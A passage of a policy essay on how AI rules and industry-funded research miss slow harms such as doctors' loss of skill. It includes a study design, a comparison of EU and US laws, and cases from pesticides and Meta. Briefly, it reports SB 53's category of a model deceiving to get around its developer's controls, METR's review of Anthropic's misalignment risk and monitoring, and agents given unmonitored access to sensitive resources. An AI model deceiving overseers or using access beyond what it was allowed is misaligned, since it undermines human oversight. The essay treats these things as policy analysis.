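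One proposed list of data that governments could request begins with simple totals, such as how much each industry and region uses AI. Collecting these totals wouldn't require reading anyone's messages, and there is a precedent, since Britain's statistics office already receives aggregated data from payment companies. Companies may object that the figures would help competitors. The totals would also miss some use, because people can run openly released models on their own computers.

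Regional totals would help researchers decide where to look, but they are weak evidence of cause, because regions that use more AI probably differ in other ways too. Linking individual records would give better evidence but intrude more on privacy. One compromise is to link records only for people who consent, such as members of a panel.

### A design for detecting loss of skill among doctors

A health service could combine a panel with a holdout group to find out whether doctors lose skill when they use AI. Suppose it plans to introduce the colonoscopy tool at 74 hospitals, each with five doctors who do the procedure, but cannot equip all the hospitals at once.

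1. For the baseline, the service calculates how often each doctor found an adenoma in the last 150 colonoscopies before any hospital gets the tool.
2. It draws lots to decide which 37 hospitals get the tool immediately. The other 37 wait two years and serve as the holdout group.
3. All 370 doctors join a panel, and the service follows them even if they change hospitals.
4. Equipped hospitals switch the tool off on randomly chosen days until each doctor has done 50 unaided colonoscopies that year. The service compares these with 50 randomly chosen ones by each doctor in the holdout group.
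5. Statisticians who work for neither the service nor the manufacturer review the results after 12 and 24 months.
6. Before the start, the health regulator names the smallest loss that matters. Here it is three percentage points, which would mean about 300 more patients with no adenoma found in every 10,000 unaided colonoscopies.

The number of doctors needed comes from the formula for comparing two groups. With a detection rate of about 28%, a doctor's result varies by chance with a standard deviation of 3.7 points over 150 colonoscopies and 6.3 over 50. If doctors' true rates also drift by about 4 points, the change from baseline has a standard deviation of about 8.4 points. A loss of 3 points is then 0.36 standard deviations, and detecting it requires about 122 doctors per group. Allowing for similarities between colleagues (an ICC of 0.05) raises this to 146, and assuming a fifth of the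 doctors leave raises it to about 182. Thirty-seven hospitals with five doctors each provide 185.

At the 24-month review, the confidence interval would extend about 2.1 points either side of the estimate. The regulator commits itself in advance to one of three responses:

- If the whole interval shows a loss, which in practice means an estimate above about 2.1 points, every hospital using the tool must schedule regular unaided sessions for its doctors and test them each year.
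- If the interval excludes a loss of 3 points or more, hospitals carry on as before and the service tests a smaller sample each year.
- If neither is true, the study continues with more hospitals.

A true loss of 3 points would have an 80% chance of triggering the first response. If there were no loss, the study would have about an 80% chance of ruling out a 3-point loss. Looking at the results twice increases the risk of a false alarm, so the 12-month review would trigger action only if a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times.

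The unaided days could distort the result. At the pace of the doctors in the Polish study, 50 colonoscopies would be about 30% of a year's work, and that much practice might preserve a skill that constant use of AI would erode. The service could check for this by having some hospitals with the tool save all their unaided days for the last few months. Doctors in the holdout hospitals will probably find fewer adenomas without the tool, so the holdout is easier to justify if those hospitals would have had to wait anyway. The comparison ends once they get the tool, so detecting a loss that takes five years to develop would require a longer wait or a different design.

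The triggered action is to have doctors practice rather than to withdraw the tool, because patients may still be better off with it. If the tool adds 3 points to detection in the 95% of colonoscopies that use it, and doctors lose 3 points in the other 5%, overall detection still rises by 2.7 points. The loss would matter more at a hospital where the tool often fails, or for a doctor who moves to a hospital without it.

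## What AI law requires after release

The laws that apply to AI after release mostly require companies to report particular events, such as a death or a theft of the model. A gradual loss of skill doesn't trigger these requirements because it isn't a particular event. Some laws also require monitoring, but mainly of the AI system rather than the people who use it. A health service would therefore have to choose to run a study like the one with 74 hospitals.

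To compare the laws, suppose a company builds a colonoscopy tool on one of the largest general-purpose AI models and sells it to hospitals in Europe and the United States. After three years, doctors who use the tool find an adenoma in 25% of the colonoscopies they do without it, down from 28%. The tool is as accurate as ever. Nobody has noticed the decline, because no hospital compares its doctors' unaided results from year to year.

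Nobody could detect the loss of skill from a single patient's case either. Suppose 40 in every 100 patients have an adenoma, and the doctors used to miss 12 of those 40 but now miss 15. The chance that a given missed patient is due to the loss of skill is then only one in five.

### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 places its main duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many used in medical devices, hiring and credit scoring. Under Article 73, providers, the companies that put these systems on the market, must report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) quotes the definition. A serious incident is an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to" one of these outcomes:

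- "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health"
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

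Article 73 came into force on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, but probably no company has to report under it yet. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a simplification package known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then will stay exempt unless their design changes significantly. The package did not change the definition of a serious incident.

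Even after 2028, the company in the example would not have to report the doctors' loss of skill. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 requires companies to report only breaches of fundamental rights, and harm to health is left to medical device law.

Without that exception, the case would not meet the requirement of an "incident or malfunctioning". The European Commission's draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction as a failure to work as intended or as well as the provider has stated. Neither description fits, because the tool still does what the company promised and only the doctors have changed.

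The word "indirectly" is more promising, because the draft covers harm that reaches the patient through a doctor, for example when a system wrongly classifies someone as low-risk and the doctor then overlooks an illness. But in the draft's medical examples, the system always makes the first mistake. The draft also excludes unexpected errors by users, and a regulator could easily count a missed adenoma as one if the tool was switched off at the time. Finally, the harm must be one that would not, or probably would not, have happened without the incident. A single missed adenoma would hardly qualify, since there is only a one in five chance that it would otherwise have been found.

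"Serious harm to a person's health" would be the easiest part to satisfy, since a missed adenoma can turn into cancer, though perhaps only years later. According to a footnote in the draft, authorities should generally consider the scale of a harm when judging its seriousness, which would help diffuse harms count as serious.

The Act also has a category called widespread infringement, for conduct that harms the "collective interests of individuals" in several countries. The draft gives public health as an example of such an interest, so the category may cover diffuse harms, but only if the conduct breaks EU law and, according to the draft, also qualifies as a serious incident. Selling a tool that works as promised is not illegal, so it would not meet the first condition.

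### Medical device law

Medical device law may come closer to covering slow harms. Its definition of an incident, which the draft quotes in a footnote, includes "any undesirable side-effect", which could arguably cover a loss of skill from using the tool. The EU's Medical Device Regulation also requires manufacturers to report statistically significant increases in certain incidents that are not serious enough to report one by one. Reporting trends suits slow harms, but a manufacturer can only count incidents that someone has connected with its device, and few doctors would blame the tool for an adenoma they missed when they weren't using it.

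### Monitoring under Article 72

Article 72 of the AI Act requires monitoring even when no incident has occurred. The European Commission's *Article 72* says that providers of high-risk systems must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the systems' performance "throughout their lifetime", and use them to check that the systems still comply with the Act. This suits slow harms because the monitoring is continuous. However, "performance" refers to the system, so a company could measure the tool's accuracy every day for ten years without testing any of the doctors who use it.

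A regulator could still argue for a broader reading of Article 72, because one of the requirements providers must check is that people can oversee the system effectively. A doctor who has become worse at recognising adenomas is also worse at noticing when the tool has missed one, so evidence about doctors' unaided skill is arguably evidence about oversight. This reading is not explicit in Article 72, and a company could reasonably disagree with it. Like Article 73, Article 72 has little practical effect until the high-risk rules apply.

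### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Separate rules apply to the model underneath the tool. They took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Providers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out how to do this. Companies don't have to follow the code, but those that don't must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

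The code uses the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, so the same wording excludes the doctors' case. The code's reporting rules would otherwise suit a slow harm quite well, because they cover mental as well as physical health, allow a company to name an affected group instead of a single victim, and accept approximate start and end dates.

The code's monitoring rules are broader than Article 72 because signatories gather information about a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", which could cover effects on doctors. Suggested methods include collecting feedback from users, watching social media and supporting independent research on a model's effects. But signatories can choose among these methods, and neither following a panel of users nor keeping a holdout group is on the list.

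Monitoring must also aim to find out whether a "systemic risk" has become unacceptable. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on matters such as public health. The company could argue that the risk is not specific to advanced models because doctors would lose skill just as fast with a simpler one.

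Signatories to the code must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They decide which others to add. The code mentions public mental health as an example, so they are more likely to add emotional dependence than loss of medical skill. When identifying risks, companies consider characteristics such as speed, which slow harms lack, and difficulty of reversal, which they may have.

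Under the code, monitoring also ends when the company withdraws the model from the market, which may be before a slow harm shows.

### Data for researchers under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 is better suited to slow harms, but it covers the wrong companies for this example. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks every year, even if no incident has occurred. These risks include negative effects on public health and serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being. The Act also lets approved researchers request a company's internal data to study such risks, so outsiders can investigate a harm that the company has not looked for.

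The Digital Omnibus connects these rules with the AI Act. If an AI system is part of a very large platform or search engine, or qualifies as one, the European Union uses the yearly risk assessment and audit as the starting point for judging the system too. An assistant inside a large search engine would be covered. A separate chatbot is covered only if it counts as a platform or search engine itself, which is less clear when it talks to each user in private.

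The colonoscopy tool is neither a platform nor a search engine, so researchers could not request its data under this law. If doctors instead lost skill by asking a search engine's assistant for diagnoses, researchers could request data on how doctors used it. They would still need hospital records to find out whether the doctors had become worse at diagnosis.

### California, New York and the federal government

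The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier" models, which take more than 10^26 calculations to train. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The term covers four kinds of event:

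- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, if this results in death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come true
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly makes a catastrophe more likely

A risk counts as catastrophic only if it threatens death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control.

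Missed adenomas could harm more than 50 people. That would happen after about 34,000 unaided colonoscopies if the detection rate fell by three percentage points and one in twenty of the missed adenomas turned into cancer. But the cancers would be spread across thousands of separate examinations, so they would not count as a "single incident" under SB 53, and the model has done none of the three things on the law's list. The legislature wrote SB 53 to deal with catastrophes, so this gap reflects the law's purpose rather than a drafting mistake.

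New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that amendments signed in March brought it into line with California's law. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* shows that it also uses the term "critical safety incident", so the doctors' case would very likely fail there for the same reasons. The best-known difference is New York's shorter reporting deadline, which does not help with a harm that nobody has noticed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a comparison that predates the amendments, gives the deadline as 72 hours.

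California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has also applied since January 2026. From July 2027, it requires operators to report every year how often they referred users to a crisis service, but it does not define a reportable incident. A yearly count can show a trend without anyone having to recognise an incident, but this one covers only acute crises, so it would miss a user who slowly lost touch with friends. It would also miss harm to doctors who use AI colonoscopy tools, because the law covers only companion chatbots.

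An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the federal government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to an October analysis in Lawfare. Any test before release comes too early to detect a loss of skill among users.

### Where the doctors' case fails

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What triggers a report or study | Where the case fails |
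|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | In force, but the high-risk rules start in 2027 and 2028 | A serious incident | The medical device exception, then "incident or malfunctioning" |
| AI Act, Article 72 | Same | Nothing; monitoring is continuous | "Performance", unless this includes human oversight |
| EU medical device law | In force | A serious incident or a rise in lesser ones | Possibly nowhere, if skill loss is a "side-effect" and someone notices it |
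| EU code of practice | Voluntary; the duties behind it are enforceable | A serious incident; monitoring of systemic risks | "Incident or malfunctioning"; "specific" to advanced models |
| Digital Services Act | In force | A yearly assessment or a researcher's request | "Platform" |
| California SB 53 | In force | A critical safety incident | "Single incident" |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | A critical safety incident | Very likely the same words as in California |
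| California SB 243 | In force; yearly reports from July 2027 | A yearly count of crisis referrals | "Companion" |
| US federal framework | Voluntary | Access before release | It ends before use begins |

### The case for reporting incidents

Legislators have good reasons to build rules around incidents. A company can usually tell whether someone has died or whether a thief has copied its model, and a regulator can check whether the report arrived on time. Incident reporting also costs far less than following hundreds of doctors for two years, because a company with no incidents has nothing to file. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists uses for the reports, including preventing the same harm from recurring, discovering new risks and checking whether safeguards work.

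The European Commission also defends a high threshold in its draft, arguing as Gailmard and colleagues do that it filters out trivial reports. Lowering the threshold would help little in the doctors' case anyway. If hospitals had to report every patient whose adenoma a doctor missed, four in five reports would be about patients the doctors would have missed even before they first used the tool. To detect the loss, officials would need a baseline and the number of colonoscopies, which would amount to doing a study.

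On their own, reporting deadlines that start when a company becomes aware of an incident also give companies a reason not to look for slow harms. A company that never tests doctors without its tool will never learn of any loss of skill, so it can never be late in reporting it.

### Adding a duty to measure

Legislators could keep the incident rules and also require companies to measure a named outcome at fixed intervals. For example, the company could have to publish each year how often a sample of doctors find adenomas when working without its tool. A regulator could enforce this almost as easily as a reporting deadline, by checking that the company published the figure and based it on enough colonoscopies. Measuring outcomes would cost more, and someone would have to choose the outcome in advance, so the requirement makes sense only for harms for which there is already some evidence. The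 company would also need the hospitals' cooperation, because they hold the results.

The Commission could encourage this without a new law. By 2 September 2027, it must publish guidance on monitoring plans under Article 72, including a template that could have a section on how well users perform unaided. The Commission originally had the power to make a template binding, but the Digital Omnibus made the template voluntary, so companies could leave that section blank. California has less room to adapt, because SB 53 requires the state's technology department to review the definitions of a frontier model and its developers every year, but not the definition of a critical safety incident.

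Even a good template might not apply to the tool in the example. If the company puts the tool on the market before August 2028 and leaves its design largely unchanged, the AI Act's high-risk duties will not cover it. However, if the tool is intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, the company must still comply by 2 August 2030.

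## Research paid for by the companies concerned

If legislators required companies to measure slow harms, the companies would pay for the research and probably run much of it. Bayer did both when beekeepers first complained about Gaucho. Company funding does not make a result wrong, and without it there would be far fewer studies. But when a company and its critics report different results, outsiders need to know why.

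### Honest disagreement, bias and deliberate doubt

Scientists can disagree honestly because they used different methods or weigh the same evidence differently. Funding can bias research without anyone lying, for example if a company pays for the experiments most likely to favor its product and publishes only the favorable results. A company may also deliberately create doubt about a harm that its own staff think is real.

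| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest disagreement | The gap closes when both sides use the same method | The gap remains when they do |
| Bias from funding | Company-funded studies give more favourable results than similar independent ones | Results don't depend on the funder once the designs match |
| Deliberate doubt | Internal documents in which staff contradict what the company says in public | Internal documents in which staff believe it |

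Researchers can detect funding bias only by comparing many studies. Intentions are even harder to establish, and usually become known only if a court or a leak exposes a company's documents.

In France, Bayer-funded scientists reported that doses between 0.25 and 9 nanograms of imidacloprid per bee had no sublethal effect. Public researchers reported effects from as little as 0.075 nanograms. Maxim and van der Sluijs explain that part of the gap arose because the Bayer studies used single doses, while some of the public studies used repeated feeding. Without a standard test, nobody could tell how much of the gap was due to method.

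The differences mostly favoured Bayer, which is consistent with funding bias, but a few studies with different designs can't establish it. Scientists paid by Bayer also produced some of the most damaging numbers, including the measurements in nectar and the much lower estimate of the harmful concentration.

### Letters, lawsuits and vague figures

Bayer's representatives helped draft the protocol for the first public research, though Maxim and van der Sluijs don't establish who proposed its high detection limit. When the newspapers found out, they questioned whether the agriculture ministry was impartial.

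One public scientist said that in January 1998, as the research programme began, Bayer had threatened to sue for defamation. Bayer also wrote to the scientist's superior, asking him to influence what the scientist told the press. The superior refused, but advised extreme care. Another researcher reported that managers had asked the researcher to change subject after three years' work. In 2000 a superior stopped a project on imidacloprid that already had European funding. Nobody has shown that Bayer was involved in those last two decisions.

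In 2001 Bayer sued three beekeepers' representatives for discrediting Gaucho and lost every case. One court criticised the company for trying to intimidate a union leader. The letters and lawsuits are good evidence that Bayer tried to limit criticism but poor evidence that it knew Gaucho was harmful, because a company that believes its product is safe may also sue.

Bayer's public statements were selective. In 2002 it put bees' exposure at "between 0 and 5 ppb", although scientists it funded had measured precise levels in nectar and pollen three years earlier. It also said that concentrations below 20 ppb had no negative effect on colonies, when public researchers had already reported effects on bees at much lower levels. Four years later, its French website still left out the 2003 scientific committee's finding of a worrying risk. However, Maxim and van der Sluijs cite no internal document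 showing that Bayer intended to mislead. They asked a Bayer researcher what company-funded scientists had experienced but received no information, so the evidence about pressure comes from one side.

### Expert committees that answered different questions

Official experts added to the confusion. In 1997, the Commission for Toxic Products was already discussing whether Gaucho was "the only cause" of bees' problems. Five years later, it gave its unrequested answer about all French losses. Bees die of many causes, so the commission could have given the same answer about almost any insecticide, however harmful.

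One innocent explanation is that the commission was overworked and had only one bee specialist. According to a former member, it did not consult its honeybee working group until 2000 because two people in the group kept bees and so had an interest in a ban. Yet the ministry let representatives of Bayer, which had a much larger interest in the outcome, help plan the public research.

The choice of literature also mattered. The food safety agency's 2009 report, which described its own survey as "almost exhaustive", shared only five references with the scientific committee's 2003 report. The agency used 173 references that had been available to the committee but that the committee had left out. Both groups may have chosen honestly, since the committee was studying the risk from an insecticide and the agency was studying why colonies die. Readers could judge this better if each group had published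 its rules for including a study before it began.

### Bayer's reply and the authors' answer

The European Environment Agency printed a reply to Maxim and van der Sluijs from Richard Schmuck, head of environmental safety at Bayer CropScience. He objected that they had assumed from the start that Gaucho was the key cause of the losses and had passed over research on disease, lost habitat and bad weather. He wrote that monitoring in Belgium, France, Germany and the United States had found no correlation between colony losses and neonicotinoid-coated seed, and that French colonies had continued to die after the suspension.

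Maxim and van der Sluijs answered that they had written about sunflower and maize areas, not about every lost colony. They pointed out that cancer deaths are no reason to ignore car accidents. This fairly answers the charge that they blamed one cause for everything. It is a weaker answer to the monitoring results, which count against a large effect on colony deaths but provide little evidence about lost foragers or honey.

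Schmuck also noted that farmers in Argentina, Australia, Bulgaria and Croatia still used Gaucho on sunflowers without reports of related losses. The authors replied that the product now contained much less imidacloprid than it had in France in the 1990s. The Bulgarian and Croatian surveys had asked 1.3% and 3.6% of beekeepers about winter losses and included no chemical analysis. One of the surveys mentioned bees avoiding sunflowers in northern Bulgaria.

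His most revealing argument was that aphids, which laboratory tests had shown to be ten times more sensitive to Gaucho than bees, returned to treated sunflowers before the plants flowered. Bayer had deduced from this, before Gaucho went on sale, that the flowers would not affect bees. The paper objected that aphids, unlike bees, don't store food for months or live in colonies with divided labour. Bayer had also made the same mistake as the official tests, because an aphid's survival on a sunflower shows only that the dose didn't kill it.

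### The 2017 field experiment

Bayer and Syngenta later helped pay for an experiment whose results they disputed. The Centre for Ecology & Hydrology (CEH), a British research institute, designed and ran it. *Country-specific effects of neonicotinoid pesticides on honey bees and wild bees* (Woodcock, Bullock and colleagues, 2017) reports results from 33 sites with an average of 63 hectares of oilseed rape each. The researchers grouped the sites in threes, more than 3.2 kilometres apart. In each group, they randomly assigned one site to each treatment: seed coated with Bayer's clothianidin, seed coated with Syngenta's thiamethoxam, or seed with no neonicotinoid. They put honeybees, bumblebees and solitary bees at every site, and followed the honeybees through the next winter.

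| Country | Sites per treatment | Honeybees during flowering | Honeybees after winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 4 | Negative effects | 24% fewer workers with clothianidin; no significant effect of thiamethoxam |
| United Kingdom | 4 | Negative effects | Too few surviving hives to analyse |
| Germany | 3 | Positive effects | No effect found |

In Britain only 23 of 72 hives survived, and even at the untreated sites 58% of hives died. Among the wild bees, the seed treatment had no direct effect on how many queens the bumblebees produced or how many egg cells the solitary bees made. Both numbers were lower in nests with more neonicotinoid residue, including imidacloprid, which nobody had applied for the experiment, but residues explained only 0.8% of the variation in the number of egg cells.

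The companies contributed about $1.5 million each, according to Agri-Pulse (2017), and a British public research council paid for the work on wild bees. CEH published the design in September 2014 and a study plan the following April, had an independent committee scrutinise the project, and later released the data. During the study, Bayer and Syngenta repeatedly asked for the raw data on wild bees and the scientists refused, according to *‘I don’t appreciate them calling me a liar’* on Greenpeace's news site, Unearthed.

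In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to CEH study of the effects of neonics on honeybees*, Peter Campbell of Syngenta, who had also worked on the company's four-year thiamethoxam trial, accused CEH of misrepresenting the results. CEH had sent Syngenta 258 analyses of the honeybee data. Nine showed harm, seven showed a benefit, 238 showed no significant effect and four had too little data. Chance alone would produce about 13 significant results at the 5% level, and there were 16. Campbell added that the effects seen during flowering had disappeared before the winter, and that the paper left out the data from that period.

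The count is compatible with chance, as Campbell said. But it weights every measurement equally, and a non-significant result from so few sites doesn't mean there was no effect. Ben Woodcock, the lead author, told Unearthed that the paper reported the core measures that regulators use. Leaving out the autumn data made the paper less complete, though a recovery in autumn would not cancel a smaller colony in spring.

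The two sides also disagreed about analysing each country separately. Bayer and Syngenta emphasised the German results, and Bayer concluded that neonicotinoids pose no danger to healthy hives with varied flowers nearby. Woodcock replied that dividing the experiment by country leaves so few sites that a real effect would be almost impossible to detect. He is right that three German sites per treatment can't show safety, because his team had earlier calculated that detecting a 20% change in colony size would take seven pairs of sites.

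The 24% figure comes from Hungary alone, with four sites per treatment. Analysing the countries together gives a better estimate of chance variation because it uses all 33 sites, but it doesn't add any Hungarian colonies. Small studies that find a significant effect also tend to overestimate it, so the true loss in Hungary may well have been smaller. The experiment is reasonable evidence that clothianidin can harm honeybee colonies in some conditions, but weak evidence about how much or how often.

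Outside scientists disagreed, and their funding did not fully explain the split. Dave Goulson of the University of Sussex said it was no longer tenable to claim that neonicotinoids do not harm bees. Lin Field, whose department at Rothamsted Research received some money from Bayer and Syngenta, thought no firm conclusion was possible. Norman Carreck and Rob Smith, who declared no industry funding, had similar doubts.

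The funding evidently did not make the paper favourable to the companies. CEH controlled the design, the data and the decision to publish, and the companies could only dispute the results afterwards.

### The retracted glyphosate review

In 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, which concluded that Roundup, Monsanto's glyphosate weedkiller, poses no health risk to humans. In 2017 a lawsuit made public an email in which a Monsanto employee suggested that the company write a new paper, while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak", and recalled that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review this way.

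The journal retracted the review in November 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025). The journal's editor, Martin van den Berg, objected mainly that Monsanto employees had apparently helped write the article without being named as authors. He also criticised the authors for basing their conclusion about cancer on Monsanto's unpublished studies when others existed. The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025) quotes his concern about the authors' "independence and accountability".

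Other researchers had cited the review 614 times. The editor said nobody had complained to him until July 2025, when Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes asked for a retraction after studying the article's influence. The New Zealand Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years* includes a statement disclosing that they also had a funder, the Rockefeller Family Fund.

Bayer, which has since bought Monsanto, replied that the article's acknowledgements thanked Monsanto's scientists, and that regulators worldwide consider glyphosate safe when used as directed. In July 2026 more than 60 scientists demanded that the journal reverse the retraction. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, argue that the editor found no fraud or scientific error, that Williams, Kroes and Munro disclosed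 the limits on their access to data, and that later expert panels reached similar conclusions. Several signatories work or worked for the chemical company Dow or for consultancies, and others are university toxicologists.

The critics are right that the retraction doesn't show that glyphosate causes cancer. But readers trusted the review partly because three outside scientists appeared to have written it. The email indicates that Monsanto concealed who wrote the review, but not that its staff disbelieved what they wrote. The account of Bayer's conduct in France lacks this kind of internal evidence.

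### Who pays for AI research and who controls the data

AI companies pay for some of the main studies of how AI affects its users. OpenAI worked with MIT on the four-week chatbot trial, Google tested its own tutor, and Anthropic searched its users' conversations. Public bodies paid for others, such as the Polish colonoscopy study. Independent researchers can give people exams or surveys without a developer's help, but for other kinds of research they have to find workarounds, such as the browser extension Zhao and colleagues used.

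The best-documented example of outsiders working with a company's data comes from social media. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, covered the research costs of its studies of the 2020 US election but did not pay the outside academics who worked on them. The academics registered their plans in advance and had the final say over the papers, while Meta's staff controlled the raw data and ran the analyses. In *Science* in 2023, Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, judged the research sound but called the arrangement "independence by permission".

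In one of the experiments, users saw posts in chronological order for three months instead of the order set by Meta's algorithm. Their political attitudes hardly changed. In 2024 Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to the algorithm during the experiment, which reduced the amount of untrustworthy news in the feed. Users were still assigned to groups at random, but for part of the experiment the chronological feed was compared with this altered algorithm. The result therefore can't establish how the ordinary algorithm affects people.

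Another experiment in the project produced results unfavorable to Meta. Allcott and colleagues reported in 2025 that people who left Facebook for six weeks before the election had a better emotional state than people who left for one week, by 0.06 standard deviations. For Instagram the difference was 0.04 standard deviations. About 35,000 people took part, enough to detect effects that small.

Court filings reported by Reuters in November 2025 allege that Meta ended a separate study with a similar result without publishing it. According to the filings, people in the study felt less depressed and lonely after a week without Facebook. Meta said the study's method was flawed. If the filings are accurate, the important difference between the two projects was that Meta could not decide alone whether to publish the election project's findings.

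### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside evaluators of AI companies work under similar limits. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from pursuing goals their developers did not intend. The three work for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. They thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited.

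METR based its review on an internal version of Anthropic's report. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments. Even so, the public had to rely on METR's account of the withheld examples.

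For a second review, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that the company could redact any non-public information. METR could tell readers about any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

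Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, gives an example of what the public missed. Anthropic said in its public report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, it put its best estimate at just below twice as fast and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. The two versions are consistent, but the public one sounded more certain.

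Neither review was about slow harm to users, but a study of users' loneliness or skills would need similar access, and the company would have similar reasons to withhold information. Some of those reasons are good, such as protecting trade secrets and users' privacy.

### Unfavourable findings that AI companies published

AI companies do publish some unfavourable findings. They or their staff published at least four of those about users in earlier sections. OpenAI published two, one with MIT on loneliness among heavy chatbot users and one on users with suicidal plans. Anthropic published the finding on conversations that could distort beliefs, and a team mostly from Google published the one on Reddit complaints.

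Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) discloses at least four lapses in how the company developed its models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi lists them, including one in which AI agents had unmonitored and unrestricted access to sensitive resources.

These eight disclosures show that companies sometimes publish bad news about themselves, but not how often they withhold it. The four published findings about users would be reassuring if they were four of five that the companies had made, but worrying if they were four of fifty. None of the four came from a comparison with people randomly assigned to go without AI, so a company could publish all of them and still say that nobody had shown that its product was the cause.

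### Registered plans and pooled funding

A registered study plan makes it harder to choose a convenient result afterwards, but only if it names the outcome and the analysis that will decide the question. With 258 analyses, both sides in the bee dispute could find something to cite. Registration can't prevent a company from funding only the studies it expects to turn out well for it, or from changing its product partway through a study, as Meta did. The contract should therefore require the company to record any product changes during the study and tell the researchers about them.

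Pooled funding would prevent companies from choosing the research questions. Each developer would pay into a fund according to its number of users, and a public board would choose the studies and the researchers. The Health Effects Institute in the United States has worked in a similar way since 1980, with money from the government and the car industry. After the industry disputed studies linking air pollution to early death, the institute published a reanalysis in 2000 that largely confirmed their findings.

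The cost would be modest for large developers. Paying participants $100 each in a trial with 6,270 people per group would cost about $1.25 million, less than either Bayer or Syngenta gave CEH. Contributions would have to be compulsory, or a company could stop contributing after a bad result. Researchers on public salaries need this protection too, because badly funded public laboratories also turn to industry for money, as Maxim and van der Sluijs note.

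### Guaranteed access to data

Independent funding is of limited use if the company can refuse to share its data. Maxim and van der Sluijs want the original studies behind pesticide approvals to be available in a free public database, and they want contracts to guarantee publication whatever the findings. For AI, a contract could let the company remove private or security-sensitive details but not conclusions. Researchers should also be free to say what kind of evidence is missing and whether their findings depend on it, as METR could in its second review.

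Publishing earlier drafts also helps. METR (2026) released both its original and its updated review of Anthropic's February report, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see what changed after the company responded.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns against relying on auditors when nobody has settled how to measure the risk, because the public then has only the auditors' opaque judgement. This problem is serious for the risk of losing control of AI, but less so for slow harms such as a loss of reading skill, because researchers already have good tests for many of them and can publish anonymous scores.

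Maxim and van der Sluijs also call for legal protection for researchers who give early warnings, because none of these measures protects a scientist from a letter like the one Bayer sent in 1998. In AI, researchers who test a product without the developer's permission would need this protection most.

### Joint studies by opponents

When the disagreement is honest, the two sides can design a study together, which psychologists call adversarial collaboration. Before anyone collects data, both sides agree on what outcome to measure, how to analyze it and the smallest effect that matters, and each writes down which result would change its mind. A developer and its critics could use this method to test whether a six-month break from chatbots affects loneliness.

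The bee experiment had company funding and an independent design, but the two sides had not agreed on what the results would mean. To get a separate answer for each country, with seven sites per treatment in each, they would have needed 63 sites instead of 33. That would have cost about €4.8 million for one year, based on the earlier estimate by Woodcock's team of €75,700 per site. They could instead have agreed to accept one answer for all three countries, which would have stopped either side from relying on the result from Germany or Hungary alone afterwards.

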